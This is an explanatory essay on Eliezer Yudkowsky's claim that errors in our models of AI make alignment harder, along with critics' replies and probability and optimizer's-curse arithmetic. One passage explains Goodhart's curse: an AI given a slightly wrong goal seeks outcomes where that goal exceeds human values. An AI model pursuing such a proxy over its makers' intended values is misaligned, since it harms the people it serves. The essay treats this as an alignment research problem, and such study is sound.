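# Yudkowsky's argument that errors in our models make AI alignment harder, not easier

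## What Yudkowsky said about wrong models, and what he concluded

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and decision theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for many years that advanced artificial intelligence is likely to kill everyone. His argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. He thinks alignment is very hard and that nobody is on course to solve it in time.

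Yudkowsky holds that when people attempt a new and difficult piece of engineering, what they fail to foresee usually hurts them. Engineers who misunderstand rocketry, for example, do not usually find that their rocket flies better than planned. This is his reply to a common objection, which is that people predict new technology badly and his model of AI (his picture of how it works, from which he predicts what it will do) must contain mistakes, so there is hope. He agrees that people predict badly and that his model contains mistakes, but not that this is a reason for hope.

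The optimistic argument from uncertainty has a crude form and a more careful one. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander named the crude form and accused the economist Tyler Cowen of it. It holds that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* presents a more careful form as a dispute between two characters. Bob tells Alice that people are bad at forecasting, especially about technologies like AGI, and that her probability of disaster should be low once she allows for this. In one real conversation of this kind, the person in Bob's position gave a probability of 0.5 per cent and the person in Alice's about 10; in another, the figures were 10 and 90. Someone at 10 per cent can therefore be on either side of the argument, which is a reason to suspect that the disagreement doesn't come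 from uncertainty. The piece's explanation is that Alice and Bob are about equally uncertain but differ over what happens by default. Uncertainty is reassuring if things go well unless something specific goes wrong, but worrying if they go badly unless someone gets many things right, as with Yudkowsky's rocket.

### The statements in order

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of anonymous invitees in an online chat, which MIRI published that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. One of them asked what he would have the field's researchers work on if he could dictate it. He first replied that he did not know. He saw no way out through hard work alone, so he could only hope for "a miracle that violates some aspect of my background model" and prepare for it without knowing what it would be. By "miracle" he meant what he later in the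 chat called a "positive model violation", an error in his picture of AI that makes the task easier than he thinks, and not an event of negligible probability. He did not yet compare the number of errors that make the task easier with the number that make it harder.

Yudkowsky made this argument on 1 April 2022 in a long post on LessWrong, the forum he had started. In it he proposes that people who think survival is out of reach should aim to "die with dignity", by which he means doing the things that would have raised the odds of survival. He allows that humanity might live if he is wrong about something fundamental in a way that makes things easier, and adds that he will obviously be wrong about all sorts of things. But he compares such errors to being fundamentally wrong about rocketry, which usually means that "the rocket explodes earlier yet, and not in a way you saw coming", rather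 than that the prototype goes exactly where its makers wanted, on the first try, on half the expected fuel. "It's possible for a model error to make your life easier," he writes, but in his view such surprises do not outnumber the ones that make it harder.

In the same post, he put numbers on how much he would discount a scheme for aligning AGI to account for unexpected disasters. If a scheme looked certain to work in theory, even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50 per cent chance in practice. If a scheme looked 40 per cent likely to work in theory, in a complicated and untested domain, he would give it no chance. These numbers are more figures of speech than estimates, but they show that he thinks unforeseen problems make success much less likely.

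Because the post appeared on April Fool's Day, it is unclear from the post alone whether he meant any of this. According to an explanation that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares endorsed, the joke was limited to the title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, and the answer to one late question, in which he half pretends that everything else was a joke. The rocket and the sentence about surprises are in neither place. The same explanation includes the concession that some phrases, such as a survival probability of "0%", were loose talk. Further evidence that he was serious is that he had spoken of dying with more dignity in the September chat, seven months before the post, and used the rocket again in front of a general audience ten months after it.

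Yudkowsky made this argument in February 2023 on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, whose hosts had invited him to talk about ChatGPT. According to the *Full Transcript*, one of them asked what a good outcome would look like. "It looks like me being wrong," he answered. He compared the AI laboratories to a team writing a new operating system who have heard of computer security but doubt that it is really so hard, and said the chance that they produce a secure system is effectively zero. For a good outcome, he said, he had to be wrong about something, "which I certainly am", and wrong "in a way that makes the problem easier rather than harder". He said that people building their first rocket should expect to be wrong about something, but that it would be surprising if their error sent the rocket "twice as high on half the fuel you thought was required" and also made it easier to steer. When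 a host suggested that the rocket would blow up instead, he agreed, then partly took it back, saying that some rockets blow up and some go places. With AI, he thinks the equivalent of an explosion would kill everyone.

Two of Yudkowsky's pages on Arbital, an online reference work that covers alignment, make related arguments, but neither states that errors in our models make alignment harder. *AI safety mindset* borrows from cryptography the rule that every new scheme, including one's own next idea, counts as flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. The reader should ask "How does this break?" before asking how it succeeds, partly because most earlier proposals failed and partly because the first smarter-than-human AI is not "humanity's millionth damn bridge". One could presume that any given plan is flawed without having a view on whether the unknown facts about AI will make alignment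 easier or harder. *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* is less closely related. It advises looking for problems in advance, since an AI may behave well until it passes some level of ability and badly afterwards, and it criticizes people in the field for being far too optimistic. But a difficulty that one can foresee is by definition not a model error.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a large online supplement. One entry in the supplement, *Are you just pessimistic?*, responds to the charge of pessimism without using the rocket analogy. It argues that researchers are trying to build AIs far smarter than any human, that they will probably succeed at some point, that present methods give people little control over where such AIs steer the future, and that most of the futures they could steer toward are bad. A reviewer for Lawfare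 objected that the book leaves questions open, including how difficult alignment is. Even if the reviewer is right, the older argument is still needed, because the dispute is then over what to expect from a problem whose difficulty is unsettled. The April 2022 post remains the fullest statement of Yudkowsky's answer.

### Three strengths of the claim

These statements do not all claim the same thing, and a critic who refutes one of them may leave the others standing.

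The weakest claim is that good surprises are rare. In the Bankless transcript, Yudkowsky strictly says only that it would be surprising if an error made a rocket go twice as high. Someone could agree and add that ruinous errors are also rare, because competent engineers catch most of them before launch.

A stronger claim is that bad surprises outnumber good ones. Yudkowsky's 2022 example of a rocket that "explodes earlier yet" expresses this. His general statement beside it is slightly weaker, since he denies only that most surprises are good, which allows for equal numbers of each. The context makes it fairly clear that he thinks bad surprises are more common. He calls alignment "Murphy-cursed", after the law that whatever can go wrong will, and groups it with rocket prototyping and computer security, though he considers it worse than either.

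To answer the optimist, Yudkowsky needs the still stronger claim that an unspecified error, a bare "you must be wrong somewhere", gives no net reason for hope. Showing that bad surprises outnumber good ones is not enough to establish this, because the effect of a surprise also depends on its size and on the starting chance of success. Suppose that a model gives a 1 per cent chance of success, which is odds of 1 to 99, and that a model error is equally likely to multiply or divide those odds by eight. The good error raises the chance to about 7.5 per cent and the bad one lowers it to about 0.13 per cent, so the average is 3.8 per cent, nearly four times the starting figure. A chance of 1 per cent can fall by at most one percentage point, so bad errors of this size would have to outnumber good ones by more than seven to one to bring the average back to 1 per cent. For someone who starts at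 99 per cent, equal chances of a good and a bad error lower the average to about 96 per cent.

The argument is most forceful against people who already think alignment is fairly easy, since they have the most to lose from being wrong, and Yudkowsky aimed it at them on the podcast. It fits less easily with his own pessimism, because he says that nearly all his hope lies in model error. This can be reconciled with the strong claim by asking what his low estimate already includes. If 1 per cent is what his model gives taken at face value, doubt about the model should change the figure, perhaps upwards. If the figure already allows for every way the model might fail, a reminder that he might be wrong gives him no reason to change it. He evidently means something like the latter. In the April post he expects more bad news of kinds he cannot specify, and says that good Bayesians (people who revise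 their beliefs by the rules of probability) had already counted on it. His position then depends on whether he has made the allowance correctly, and for this he needs a reason why errors should run so heavily against the engineer, such as the smallness of the target that a working design has to hit.

### Planning for a surprise one cannot name

Yudkowsky's practical conclusion is easier to accept than the claim behind it. He was worried about a way of reasoning among people who want to help. A researcher has a scheme that works only if something convenient is true of AI, such as that systems trained to behave well will keep behaving well as they grow more capable. The evidence for this is poor, but the researcher reasons that if it is false, everyone is dead anyway, so they may as well assume it is true and get on with the work. In terms of expected utility, which weights the value of each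 outcome by its probability, the argument is that all the value lies in worlds where the scheme can succeed, so only those worlds are worth planning for.

Yudkowsky had several objections to basing plans on the hope that a model is wrong in a particular helpful way. One is that some helpful error is much more likely than the particular error a given person hopes for. If the model does break "in a positive direction, for once", it will probably break somewhere nobody had picked, and the people who benefit will be those who kept working in the world as they believed it to be. Another is that schemes built on a desperate assumption tend to do harm. The people who devise them can dismiss any criticism by saying that otherwise we are all doomed, and the schemes draw effort from work that would be useful in more circumstances.

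His remaining objection is that people seldom stop at one such assumption, and the probabilities multiply. When they meet a second unpleasant fact, they reason that they may as well assume it away too, and then they do the same with a third. If each assumption has a one in five chance of being true, which is generous, the chance that the world is as the plan requires is 4 per cent with two assumptions, 0.8 per cent with three, and 1 in 3,125 with five. If the expected-utility argument were sound at all, Yudkowsky writes, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever", and the people who reason this way are usually not counting. The multiplication assumes that the convenient facts are independent, so the result is too low if one deep truth about AI would make several of them true together. But someone who adds assumptions one at a time, as each piece of bad news comes in, has not chosen them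 because they share a cause.

Yudkowsky recommended being in a position to use whichever good surprise arrives. In the September 2021 chat, he said he wanted to see a machine-learning project of significant size, staffed by people whom he or someone else had vetted, that would keep its results unpublished. He knew of no such project, and he thought that any world which got its miracle would plausibly need one. He also expected that it would not be "an instant miracle". Some discovery might make alignment possible, but turning it into a working system would still take time, perhaps much of the two years that a leading laboratory might have before others caught up, and the team would have to do that work without releasing the intermediate steps to its rivals. For similar reasons, he was unenthusiastic about a campaign to make the public afraid of AI research. It might gain a few months or years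 but leave every project too unpopular to exploit an alignment breakthrough when one came. One of the invitees replied that this could happen but was far from certain. That seems fair, because Yudkowsky's forecast of the public's reaction is itself a model and could be wrong in either direction.

He proposed measuring all such preparation by the log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the log odds are the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each additional bit doubles the odds. Gaining one bit raises a 1 per cent chance to just under 2 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance to about 67 per cent. These improvements are equal in bits, although the first looks hardly worth the trouble in percentage points.

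Measuring progress in bits has a use beyond encouragement, as an invented example shows. Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 1,000, and a lucky discovery would add eight bits, multiplying the odds by 256. The discovery alone would raise the chance of survival to about 20 per cent. Now suppose people had already gained three bits through better tools and better teams. Without the discovery, those three bits would be nearly worthless, leaving the chance below 1 per cent. With it, the chance would be about 67 per cent. The preparation helps when the model turns out to be wrong, even if nobody guessed how it would be wrong. This holds only if the earlier work is still useful after the surprise, which is a reason to prefer general competence to anything tied to one theory of AI.

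Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose approach Yudkowsky had dismissed in the April post, accepted this part outright in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Most of his reply covers disagreements. He thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident on many points and that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is". But he agrees that one should not say "well I might as well assume there's a hope" and settle into a specific, unlikely world where alignment is unrealistically easy. Even if alignment does prove easy, he writes, a person who bets this way is likely to end up "predicting the wrong way for it to be easy". He thinks maximizing log odds is the more robust way to benefit from lucky breaks. He also thinks much of humanity's chance of survival comes from the easier worlds, which is close to the hope Yudkowsky wants to discourage. So the planning rule does not depend on the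 rocket analogy, only on being unable to tell in advance where the helpful error will be.

### "Play to your outs"

Some readers who accepted the strategy disliked its name. Within about a week of the April post, the LessWrong user landfish replied with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. The phrase "play to your outs" comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where "outs" are the cards that could still win the game for a player who is far behind. A player in that position who tries to limit the damage will almost always lose slowly. It is better to work out what the outs are and play so as to be ready for one of them, however unlikely the draw.

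landfish did not think that this differed from what Yudkowsky had proposed: "the strategy is identical", he wrote, and only the state of mind is different. "Dying with dignity" made him think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting, whereas a good player who expects to lose stays alert until the game is over. He reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him of losing motivation under Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans that would fail. He also saw the obvious danger in his own phrase, that people would take it as leave to bet on a comfortable improbability, and he drew a line that the April post lacks. Several things may all have to go right for humanity to survive. To pick one of them and work on it, while doubting that the others will come together, is reasonable in his view, because any successful plan would need that piece. To pretend that the others are already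 in place is the error Yudkowsky had described.

The commenters under the "outs" post mostly criticized the analogy, because a Magic player knows what is in the deck and nobody knows this about AI. One suggested that anyone who adopts the slogan should first imagine someone screaming "you do not know all your outs" until they feel it in their bones. A person who plays to the outs they can think of may ruin others they never noticed. landfish conceded that he did not currently know of any outs. He said he was working on things an out might require, but in practice that is hard to distinguish from earning dignity. The comment most relevant to model error was that sometimes the out is for the next few turns to go less badly than expected. No particular card represents that out, so almost any attempt to play towards one will do worse than ordinary good play.

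## Why an unforeseen error would hurt a design more often than help it

Yudkowsky has asserted this asymmetry more often than he has argued for it. He came nearest to a general reason in November 2021, in an online chat with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*. He said that rockets explode because the strains and temperatures are large compared with what the materials can stand, whereas people imagine that something special has to go wrong first. Engineers therefore have to constrain every part of the design to prevent an explosion, he argued, and the less they understand, the less able they are to force the outcome they want. He added that engineers who are wrong about a rocket do not find that they underestimated the strength of steel and that the rocket came back with fewer scratches than expected.

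The large strains on a rocket explain why rockets are hard to build, but not why mistakes about them should usually turn out badly, since an engineer who knows that the strains are large could just as easily overestimate them as underestimate them. Three mechanisms could explain why errors usually hurt: designers tune a design to a mistaken picture of the world, they choose whichever plan looks best, and they hope for properties that cannot go together. Yudkowsky made only the third argument for this purpose. The other two are reconstructions, though he has used the mathematics of choosing among plans elsewhere.

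### A design tuned to the wrong world

An engineer chooses a design's settings to work as well as possible in the world the engineer expects. If the world differs from that expectation in either direction, those settings are no longer the best ones. Let *e* be the difference, which can be positive or negative, and suppose that performance is 100 − 10*e*². With no difference, performance is 100. A difference of 1 in either direction lowers it to 90, and a difference of 2 lowers it to 60. Positive and negative differences may be equally likely, but both lower performance. If *e* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then *e*² averages 1 and performance averages 90.

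The formula uses a square because the top of a smooth hill is level, so for small steps away from it the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance. The losses also add up across settings. A design with ten settings, each tuned to a separate fact and subject to an independent error of this size, would lose 100 points on average, which is all the points it had. This fits Yudkowsky's remark about constraining every part of a rocket.

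A single error matters more when the margin is small. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve. About one launch in twenty fails if the rocket needs a performance of only 60 to reach orbit, but nearly half fail if it needs 95.

The tuning argument works only if the design was already close to its best point. Suppose the designers are three units away from it, through ignorance or too much caution, and so expect a performance of 10. An unforeseen error of one unit towards the best point raises performance to 60, and an error of one unit the other way lowers it to −60. Good and bad surprises are then about equally common. If performance cannot fall below zero, because an exploded rocket is the worst outcome, the two results are 60 and 0, which average 30, three times what the designers expected. By Yudkowsky's account, nobody has a working design for alignment, so an error has little tuning to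 spoil. The argument applies to people who have a scheme and expect it to work.

The argument also fails if the error concerns how high the best point is. Steel that is stronger than the tables show raises the maximum performance of every rocket made from it. If that maximum averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the rocket's performance still averages 90, but it now beats 100 about one time in three. Yudkowsky's steel example involves this kind of error, so tuning cannot be his reason for expecting steel to perform worse than predicted. Engineers would have to overestimate the maximum systematically, which they may do if they choose among several plans.

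### Choosing the plan that looks best

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) showed that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose there are ten plans, all worth exactly 0, and the estimate for each contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the planner picks the highest of the ten, which averages about 1.54. Since the chosen plan is worth 0, the average disappointment is also about 1.54. It is 0.56 with two plans and 0.85 with three, so it grows with the number of plans, though more and more slowly.

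The general result holds even if the errors do not follow a bell curve. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let C be the chosen plan and B the plan that is truly best. C's true value is at most B's, but its estimate must be at least B's, since the planner chose it. C's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for B. Because B's estimate is fair, that difference averages zero for B, so it averages zero or more for C.

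The theorem suggests that a researcher who compares many alignment schemes and picks the most promising one has probably picked one whose flaws they underestimate. Across all the schemes, errors could help as often as they hurt, but in the scheme that somebody builds, they would mostly hurt.

Ten equally good plans are the worst case, however. When some options are clearly better than others, the planner usually picks the best one for its true value rather than because of a lucky error. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options whose true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with noise of 1. Their *Correction to* the paper (2007) corrects a simulation error that had made the published disappointments too small. In the corrected figures, the disappointment is 0.85, 0.54, 0.21 and 0.07 when Δ is 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The chance of picking the best option rises from a third to 98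 per cent over the same range.

The curse also weakens when the estimates share their errors, which is a more serious limit for Yudkowsky's purpose. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the chosen option looks half a unit too good on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's more practical example, a set of research strategies that all rely on one estimate of the chance of technical success. A mistaken picture of how AI works is also a shared error. It makes every alignment scheme look better or worse at once, and choosing among the schemes does not make the error more likely to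 be optimistic. The curse can therefore explain why a particular scheme disappoints, but not why an error in our model of AI should be bad news in general.

The curse makes the forecast wrong, but it doesn't necessarily make the choice worse. In the example with ten plans, the planner loses nothing by picking the one that looks best, because the others are worth 0 too. The choice does get worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, a page from Arbital, describes five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have noise of $2, and five worth −$20 each, whose estimates have noise of $100. The best-looking of the five bad actions appears to be worth about $96 on average, and someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will pick a bad one about nine times in ten. Alignment schemes that nobody understands well probably have the noisiest estimates, so this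 case may be more relevant to alignment.

Goodhart's curse is Yudkowsky's term for a problem with choices made by an AI instead of by its designers. If people try to give an AI their values, V, but give it a slightly different goal, U, an AI that searches for outcomes with a high U will tend to find those where U is higher than V. Errors that make U lower than V matter less, because the AI has no reason to seek them out. The page uses this to explain why alignment is hard in the way that rockets are hard, and it is a better argument than the one about researchers, because a powerful AI would search far more options than they do. But according to the page, nobody has convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse. If U and V follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, an outcome four standard deviations above average on U is, on average, two above average on V, which is disappointing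 but still very good.

### Properties that cannot coexist

Yudkowsky's own argument, in the chat with Shah, was that optimists describe AGI so abstractly that its properties can change from one question to the next. They picture a helpful AI handing over complete recipes for protein factories that build nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem when asked how safe it would be. He compared them to alchemists who hope for a single metal with the shine of gold, the hardness of steel and the ability of flesh to heal itself. He concluded that any consistent and reasonable story about the underlying mechanisms gives a less optimistic forecast than freely combining the properties one would like. Shah replied that he did not understand why this would be true of *any* such story.

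MIRI released the chat on 28 February 2022, according to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), and invited questions in a public thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. There the LessWrong user Vaniver argued Yudkowsky's side. He noted that requiring a story's properties to be consistent might not make it less optimistic than combining them freely, since the properties might turn out to be compatible, but it could not make the story more optimistic. If there is some chance that the properties are incompatible, one should therefore expect the consistent story to be less optimistic. Soares gave a toy example in which somebody who thinks about numbers only as "even" or "odd" claims to be imagining one that is both. Showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd does not support the claim. The person would need to produce one number with all the required properties, and Soares thought that hardly anyone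 did the equivalent for hopeful stories about AGI.

Shah accepted the abstract point but thought it too weak to matter. Somebody who freely combined the most optimistic properties would put the chance of disaster at about zero. His own estimate was far higher, so he was evidently not doing that. He was trying to predict what AI systems would be like from what their training selects for. Vaniver replied that one unchecked assumption can lead somebody to put the chance of doom at 5 per cent when it is really 100. Shah said that extra freedom in a model does not by itself push the answer in a known direction: "you need to posit a bias before you can predict a systematic direction". Yudkowsky thought Shah was biased towards optimism, and Shah disagreed. Vaniver thought Yudkowsky suspects nearly everyone of this bias until shown otherwise.

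To make the disagreement precise, Shah described a method in which one lists the features the world must have for a scheme to work, estimates the probability of each, and multiplies the probabilities as if the features were independent. Vaniver tried this on whole numbers. Half of them are even and half are odd, so the method implies that a quarter are both, when in fact none are. Shah replied that half are even and a quarter are divisible by 4, so the method implies that an eighth are both, when in fact a quarter are, because every number divisible by 4 is even. Multiplying overestimates the chance that all the features hold when they tend to exclude each other, and underestimates it when they tend to occur together. Without knowing which is more common, one cannot say whether the method favours optimists.

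Shah is right about the arithmetic, but he conceded that the errors become systematic once a person uses such estimates to search for a solution. Suppose ten schemes all depend on the same feature of the world, which has a 10 per cent chance of being real. Someone who treats the schemes as independent will put the chance that at least one works at 65 per cent, when it is at most 10 per cent. Shah said that he did not reason this way, and he may not have. But a field that keeps proposing schemes until one looks workable is also searching, and it is likely to stop at a scheme whose contradictions nobody has noticed.

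Vaniver's practical example was an analysis of cultured meat, as he understood it. Some of the things that matter improve as a bioreactor gets bigger, and others as it gets smaller, so forecasters who project progress on each of them separately assume a reactor that is both bigger and smaller. Shah agreed that his method would be too optimistic here if the person using it did not know about the conflict, but he gave an example from machine learning in which a long list of demanding requirements proved easier to meet together than anyone had expected.

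Yudkowsky has also warned against the opposite mistake. In Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, he argues that people who avoid confident probabilities can make anything look impossible by dividing it into enough stages. For example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, which implied less than 2 per cent overall. After Trump survived four stages, the same reasoning implied 25 per cent, while prediction markets gave him about 75. Surviving one stage was evidence that he would survive the next. A pessimist who lists everything that has to go right for alignment can make the same error.

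So the argument from incompatible properties needs a reason to think that the properties people want from an AI exclude each other. Yudkowsky's reason is that an AI able to do work important enough to save the world is dangerous because of what that work requires. If he is right, power and safety are more like "even" and "odd" than like "even" and "divisible by 4". But that is itself a claim about AI, and his model could be wrong about it.

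### How large a discount

Yudkowsky also told Shah that unpleasant surprises are more likely than pleasant ones relative to a person's first-order model, meaning the forecast taken at face value. A good second-order model corrects the forecast for its usual failings, so that both kinds of surprise are equally likely, but forming one requires extreme pessimism. His April 2022 post, for example, cuts certainty to 50 per cent and a probability of 40 per cent to zero.

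No constant factor can turn certainty into 50 per cent and also turn 40 per cent into zero. A factor of one half turns 40 per cent into 20 per cent, and a factor of zero turns certainty into zero too. The table compares some other rules, taking "certain" to mean 99 per cent.

| Rule | Scheme that looks 99% likely | Scheme that looks 40% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's figures | 50% | 0% |
| Halve the probability | 49.5% | 20% |
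| Subtract 50 points, stopping at zero | 49% | 0% |
| Divide the odds by 99 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Average the log odds with those of a 1% chance | 50% | 8% |

Subtracting 50 percentage points comes close to his figures, but it is hard to see why unforeseen trouble should lower every scheme's chance of success by the same amount. Dividing the odds by 99 is more natural. This treats the field's difficulty as evidence that is 99 times as likely to appear if a scheme fails as if it works. A 40 per cent chance then becomes 0.7 per cent, which someone speaking loosely might call zero.

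The last rule follows Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, which is to treat an estimate as noisy and combine it with a prior belief. Here the prior is that a scheme in this field has a 1 per cent chance of working, and it gets the same weight as the estimate. Ben-Haim asks where such a prior should come from, and alignment has no record of finished attempts to supply one. In the chat with Shah, Yudkowsky mentioned a "usual rate of 5% of ideas working", but he meant ideas for making AI systems more transparent, not complete schemes for aligning them.

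With this prior, the weaker scheme keeps an 8 per cent chance, which is too much to ignore. Noise makes schemes harder to tell apart, so allowing for it brings their odds closer together. Yudkowsky's figures make both schemes much less likely to work but keep their odds about as far apart as before, or further. Those figures make sense only if people judge fairly well which schemes are better but greatly overrate all of them. He therefore assumes a strong bias towards optimism, which Shah denied having.

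## Whether the pessimist's own model may be the one in error

People seem to be too optimistic about their own plans. *Inside/Outside View*, a page on LessWrong, describes an experiment in which researchers told students to picture how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping. These students expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. But Yudkowsky is predicting that other people's attempts will fail, and someone who lists the obstacles to a project can easily miss the ways round them and judge it harder than it is.

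### The engineer and the commentator

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent, raised this objection in March 2023 in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a long reply to the Bankless interview. He found the rocket passage ambiguous because the words "for those people who don't think alignment's going to be all that hard" could belong to Yudkowsky's sentence about his own errors or to the one about the rocket. If the rocket stood for the optimists' errors, Pope objected only to comparing alignment with rocketry. He thought most of the evidence pointed to alignment being easy, so he accepted that learning he was wrong about something should make him think it harder. But he took Yudkowsky to be talking about his own errors, and called that argument "an extremely serious mistake".

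Pope compared Yudkowsky to an outside commentator who says a rocket is doomed for reasons Q, R and S, rather than to the engineer who says it will work for reasons A, B and C. If the engineer turns out to be wrong about something unspecified, the rocket is less likely to work, whereas an error by the commentator makes success more likely. Pope could imagine only one position from which Yudkowsky's remark would make sense. Someone might start with a one in a million chance of survival before seeing any evidence, then find enough encouraging evidence to raise it to one in 10,000, so that losing some of that evidence would be bad news. Pope saw no sign that Yudkowsky reasons like this.

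Pope is right that an error in the pessimist's model should raise the estimated chance of survival, at least if the error is in one of the reasons for doom, but the increase may be small. Suppose a pessimist starts at even odds and has ten independent arguments, each of which doubles the odds of disaster. The chance of survival is then 1 in 1,025. If one argument fails, it rises to 1 in 513. Only a flaw that many of the arguments share would raise it much, and a flaw that undid all ten would bring it back to a half. The size of the increase therefore depends largely on whether Yudkowsky's reasons are separate or all come from one picture of how AI works.

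The effect of a pessimist's error also depends on how likely the pessimist thought success was to begin with. A commenter under Pope's post imagined a team building an enormous spacecraft full of nuclear material. A critic says it will be hard to steer, and the team says steering will be trivial because a small version flew well in the backyard. Neither side fully understands the problem, and both have made mistakes. The commenter would still expect a crash, since a critic who is wrong about one danger may have missed another, while a designer's mistake seldom improves a design. This is a fair defence of a low estimate of success, but it doesn't show that correcting the critic's errors will usually make the outlook worse. The commenter was also unsure that the comparison suited AI, where systems have often turned out more capable than their designers expected.

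### The heat shield, seen from both sides

Another commenter applied the objection to rockets. Anyone who assesses a technical problem in advance has to think of both what might go wrong and what might fix it. If they foresee that the heat of re-entry would destroy a spacecraft but not that somebody could invent better heat-resistant tiles, they will be too pessimistic. The commenter was criticizing only the analogy and took no position on how likely doom is.

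Engineers have protected spacecraft from this heat in more than one way. According to the American Ceramic Society (2022), Apollo's heat shields contained a fibreglass-reinforced epoxy composite that was meant to wear away as it carried off the heat. The Space Shuttle had ceramic tiles. A sceptic who had considered only metals might have concluded that nobody could return from orbit alive, and either invention would have proved that sceptic wrong. But a builder who has settled on tiles needs them to withstand the heat, stay attached, survive the launch and keep the frame beneath them cool. Overlooking any of these requirements makes the builder's forecast too hopeful.

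Suppose, for illustration, that the sceptic gives a 5 per cent chance that anyone will find an adequate shield, but has overlooked five unrelated approaches, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. Only one approach has to work, so the chance of success is really about 44 per cent. The builder has one design with ten known requirements and is 95 per cent sure of meeting each, which gives about 60 per cent overall. If the builder has overlooked five further requirements, each with a 90 per cent chance of being satisfied anyway, the true figure is about 35 per cent, because the design has to meet all fifteen.

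A sceptic can overlook requirements too. Someone who worries only about heat may not have considered how to steer a capsule through the upper atmosphere. An unspecified error in a forecast of difficulty can make the task look either harder or easier than it is, whereas an unspecified error in a finished design is usually harmful. Experienced builders may already have allowed for such errors. Sylvia Johnson, a retired NASA materials specialist quoted by the American Ceramic Society, says that designers of space vehicles are "fairly conservative for obvious reasons", and that a material that has landed on Mars inspires more confidence than one that has only passed tests.

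Someone replied that the heat-shield comment had misread Yudkowsky, who meant that people seldom solve a technical problem by accident. It would be surprising if Thomas Edison had chosen tungsten for his light bulb without thinking hard about filaments, and the change to tungsten in fact took decades. According to Works in Progress' *Thomas Edison, tinkerer*, Edison's earlier filament was the greatest technical risk in his lighting project until 1879, when, after painstaking experiments, one made of some sort of carbon fibre glowed for over 13 hours. Edison found it because he was looking for it, but a sceptic who had counted the filament as a reason to expect failure would still have been wrong. The example shows that solutions take work, and people are working on alignment.

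The first commenter replied that this reading did not fit the context, since Yudkowsky had been discussing how hard the whole problem is. The other commenter agreed that part of the argument was "weirdly unspoken" and tried to supply the missing part. If Yudkowsky is right and the optimists are wrong, the task is harder than people think, which is usual. The reverse would mean it is easier than people think, which is unusual. This commenter saw that the argument is weak because it treats "people" and Yudkowsky as interchangeable. Builders often underestimate difficulty, but if alignment is easy, the person who misjudged it is an outside observer, and outside observers overestimate difficulty fairly often.

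The commenter wished Yudkowsky had dealt with the "reference class tennis" here. *Inside/Outside View* attributes the phrase to Yudkowsky, who used it in a dispute with the economist Robin Hanson to describe two people each finding it obvious that a case belongs with a different set of precedents. Yudkowsky is an outsider and the laboratories are the experts if the relevant skill is making AI systems capable, but if it is getting AI systems to do what people want, he has been thinking about the problem for longer than most of them.

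Builders can also be too pessimistic. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. *Overconfident Pessimism* suggests that he was so close to the difficulties that he took his failure to see a solution as evidence that flight was extremely hard and far away, and it quotes Yudkowsky in support. Wright's error, though, was in forecasting how long the problem would take, not in judging whether a particular machine would fly.

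### A colleague's reasons for less gloom

In 2018, Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, wrote a few friends a list of reasons for hope. He published it in December 2021 as *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment*. He said that he basically agreed with Yudkowsky's picture, that the list was deliberately one-sided, and that he had become somewhat more pessimistic since writing it. That makes the list a useful check on Pope, whose optimism rests largely on a different view of how AI works.

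Bensinger's first reason is that alignment is a technical problem, and people have a remarkably good record of solving those. Showing that a problem has no clever solution requires ruling out every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of. Ten thousand failed attempts do not do that, and a single success makes them irrelevant. He added that MIRI had obtained several results in logic and decision theory that other researchers had told it were impossible even in principle. He blamed their mistake partly on people thinking that Gödel's theorems, which limit what formal systems can prove, rule out more than they do.

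This argument is better support for the claim that a solution exists than for the claim that anyone will find it in time. In the discussion under the list, Bensinger said that with enough time people could probably achieve any practical goal in computer science, including reliably aligning neural networks, but he was worried about what they could do in the few years around the arrival of AGI. Wilbur Wright's estimate of when people would fly was off by half a century, but nothing terrible would have happened if flight had taken that long.

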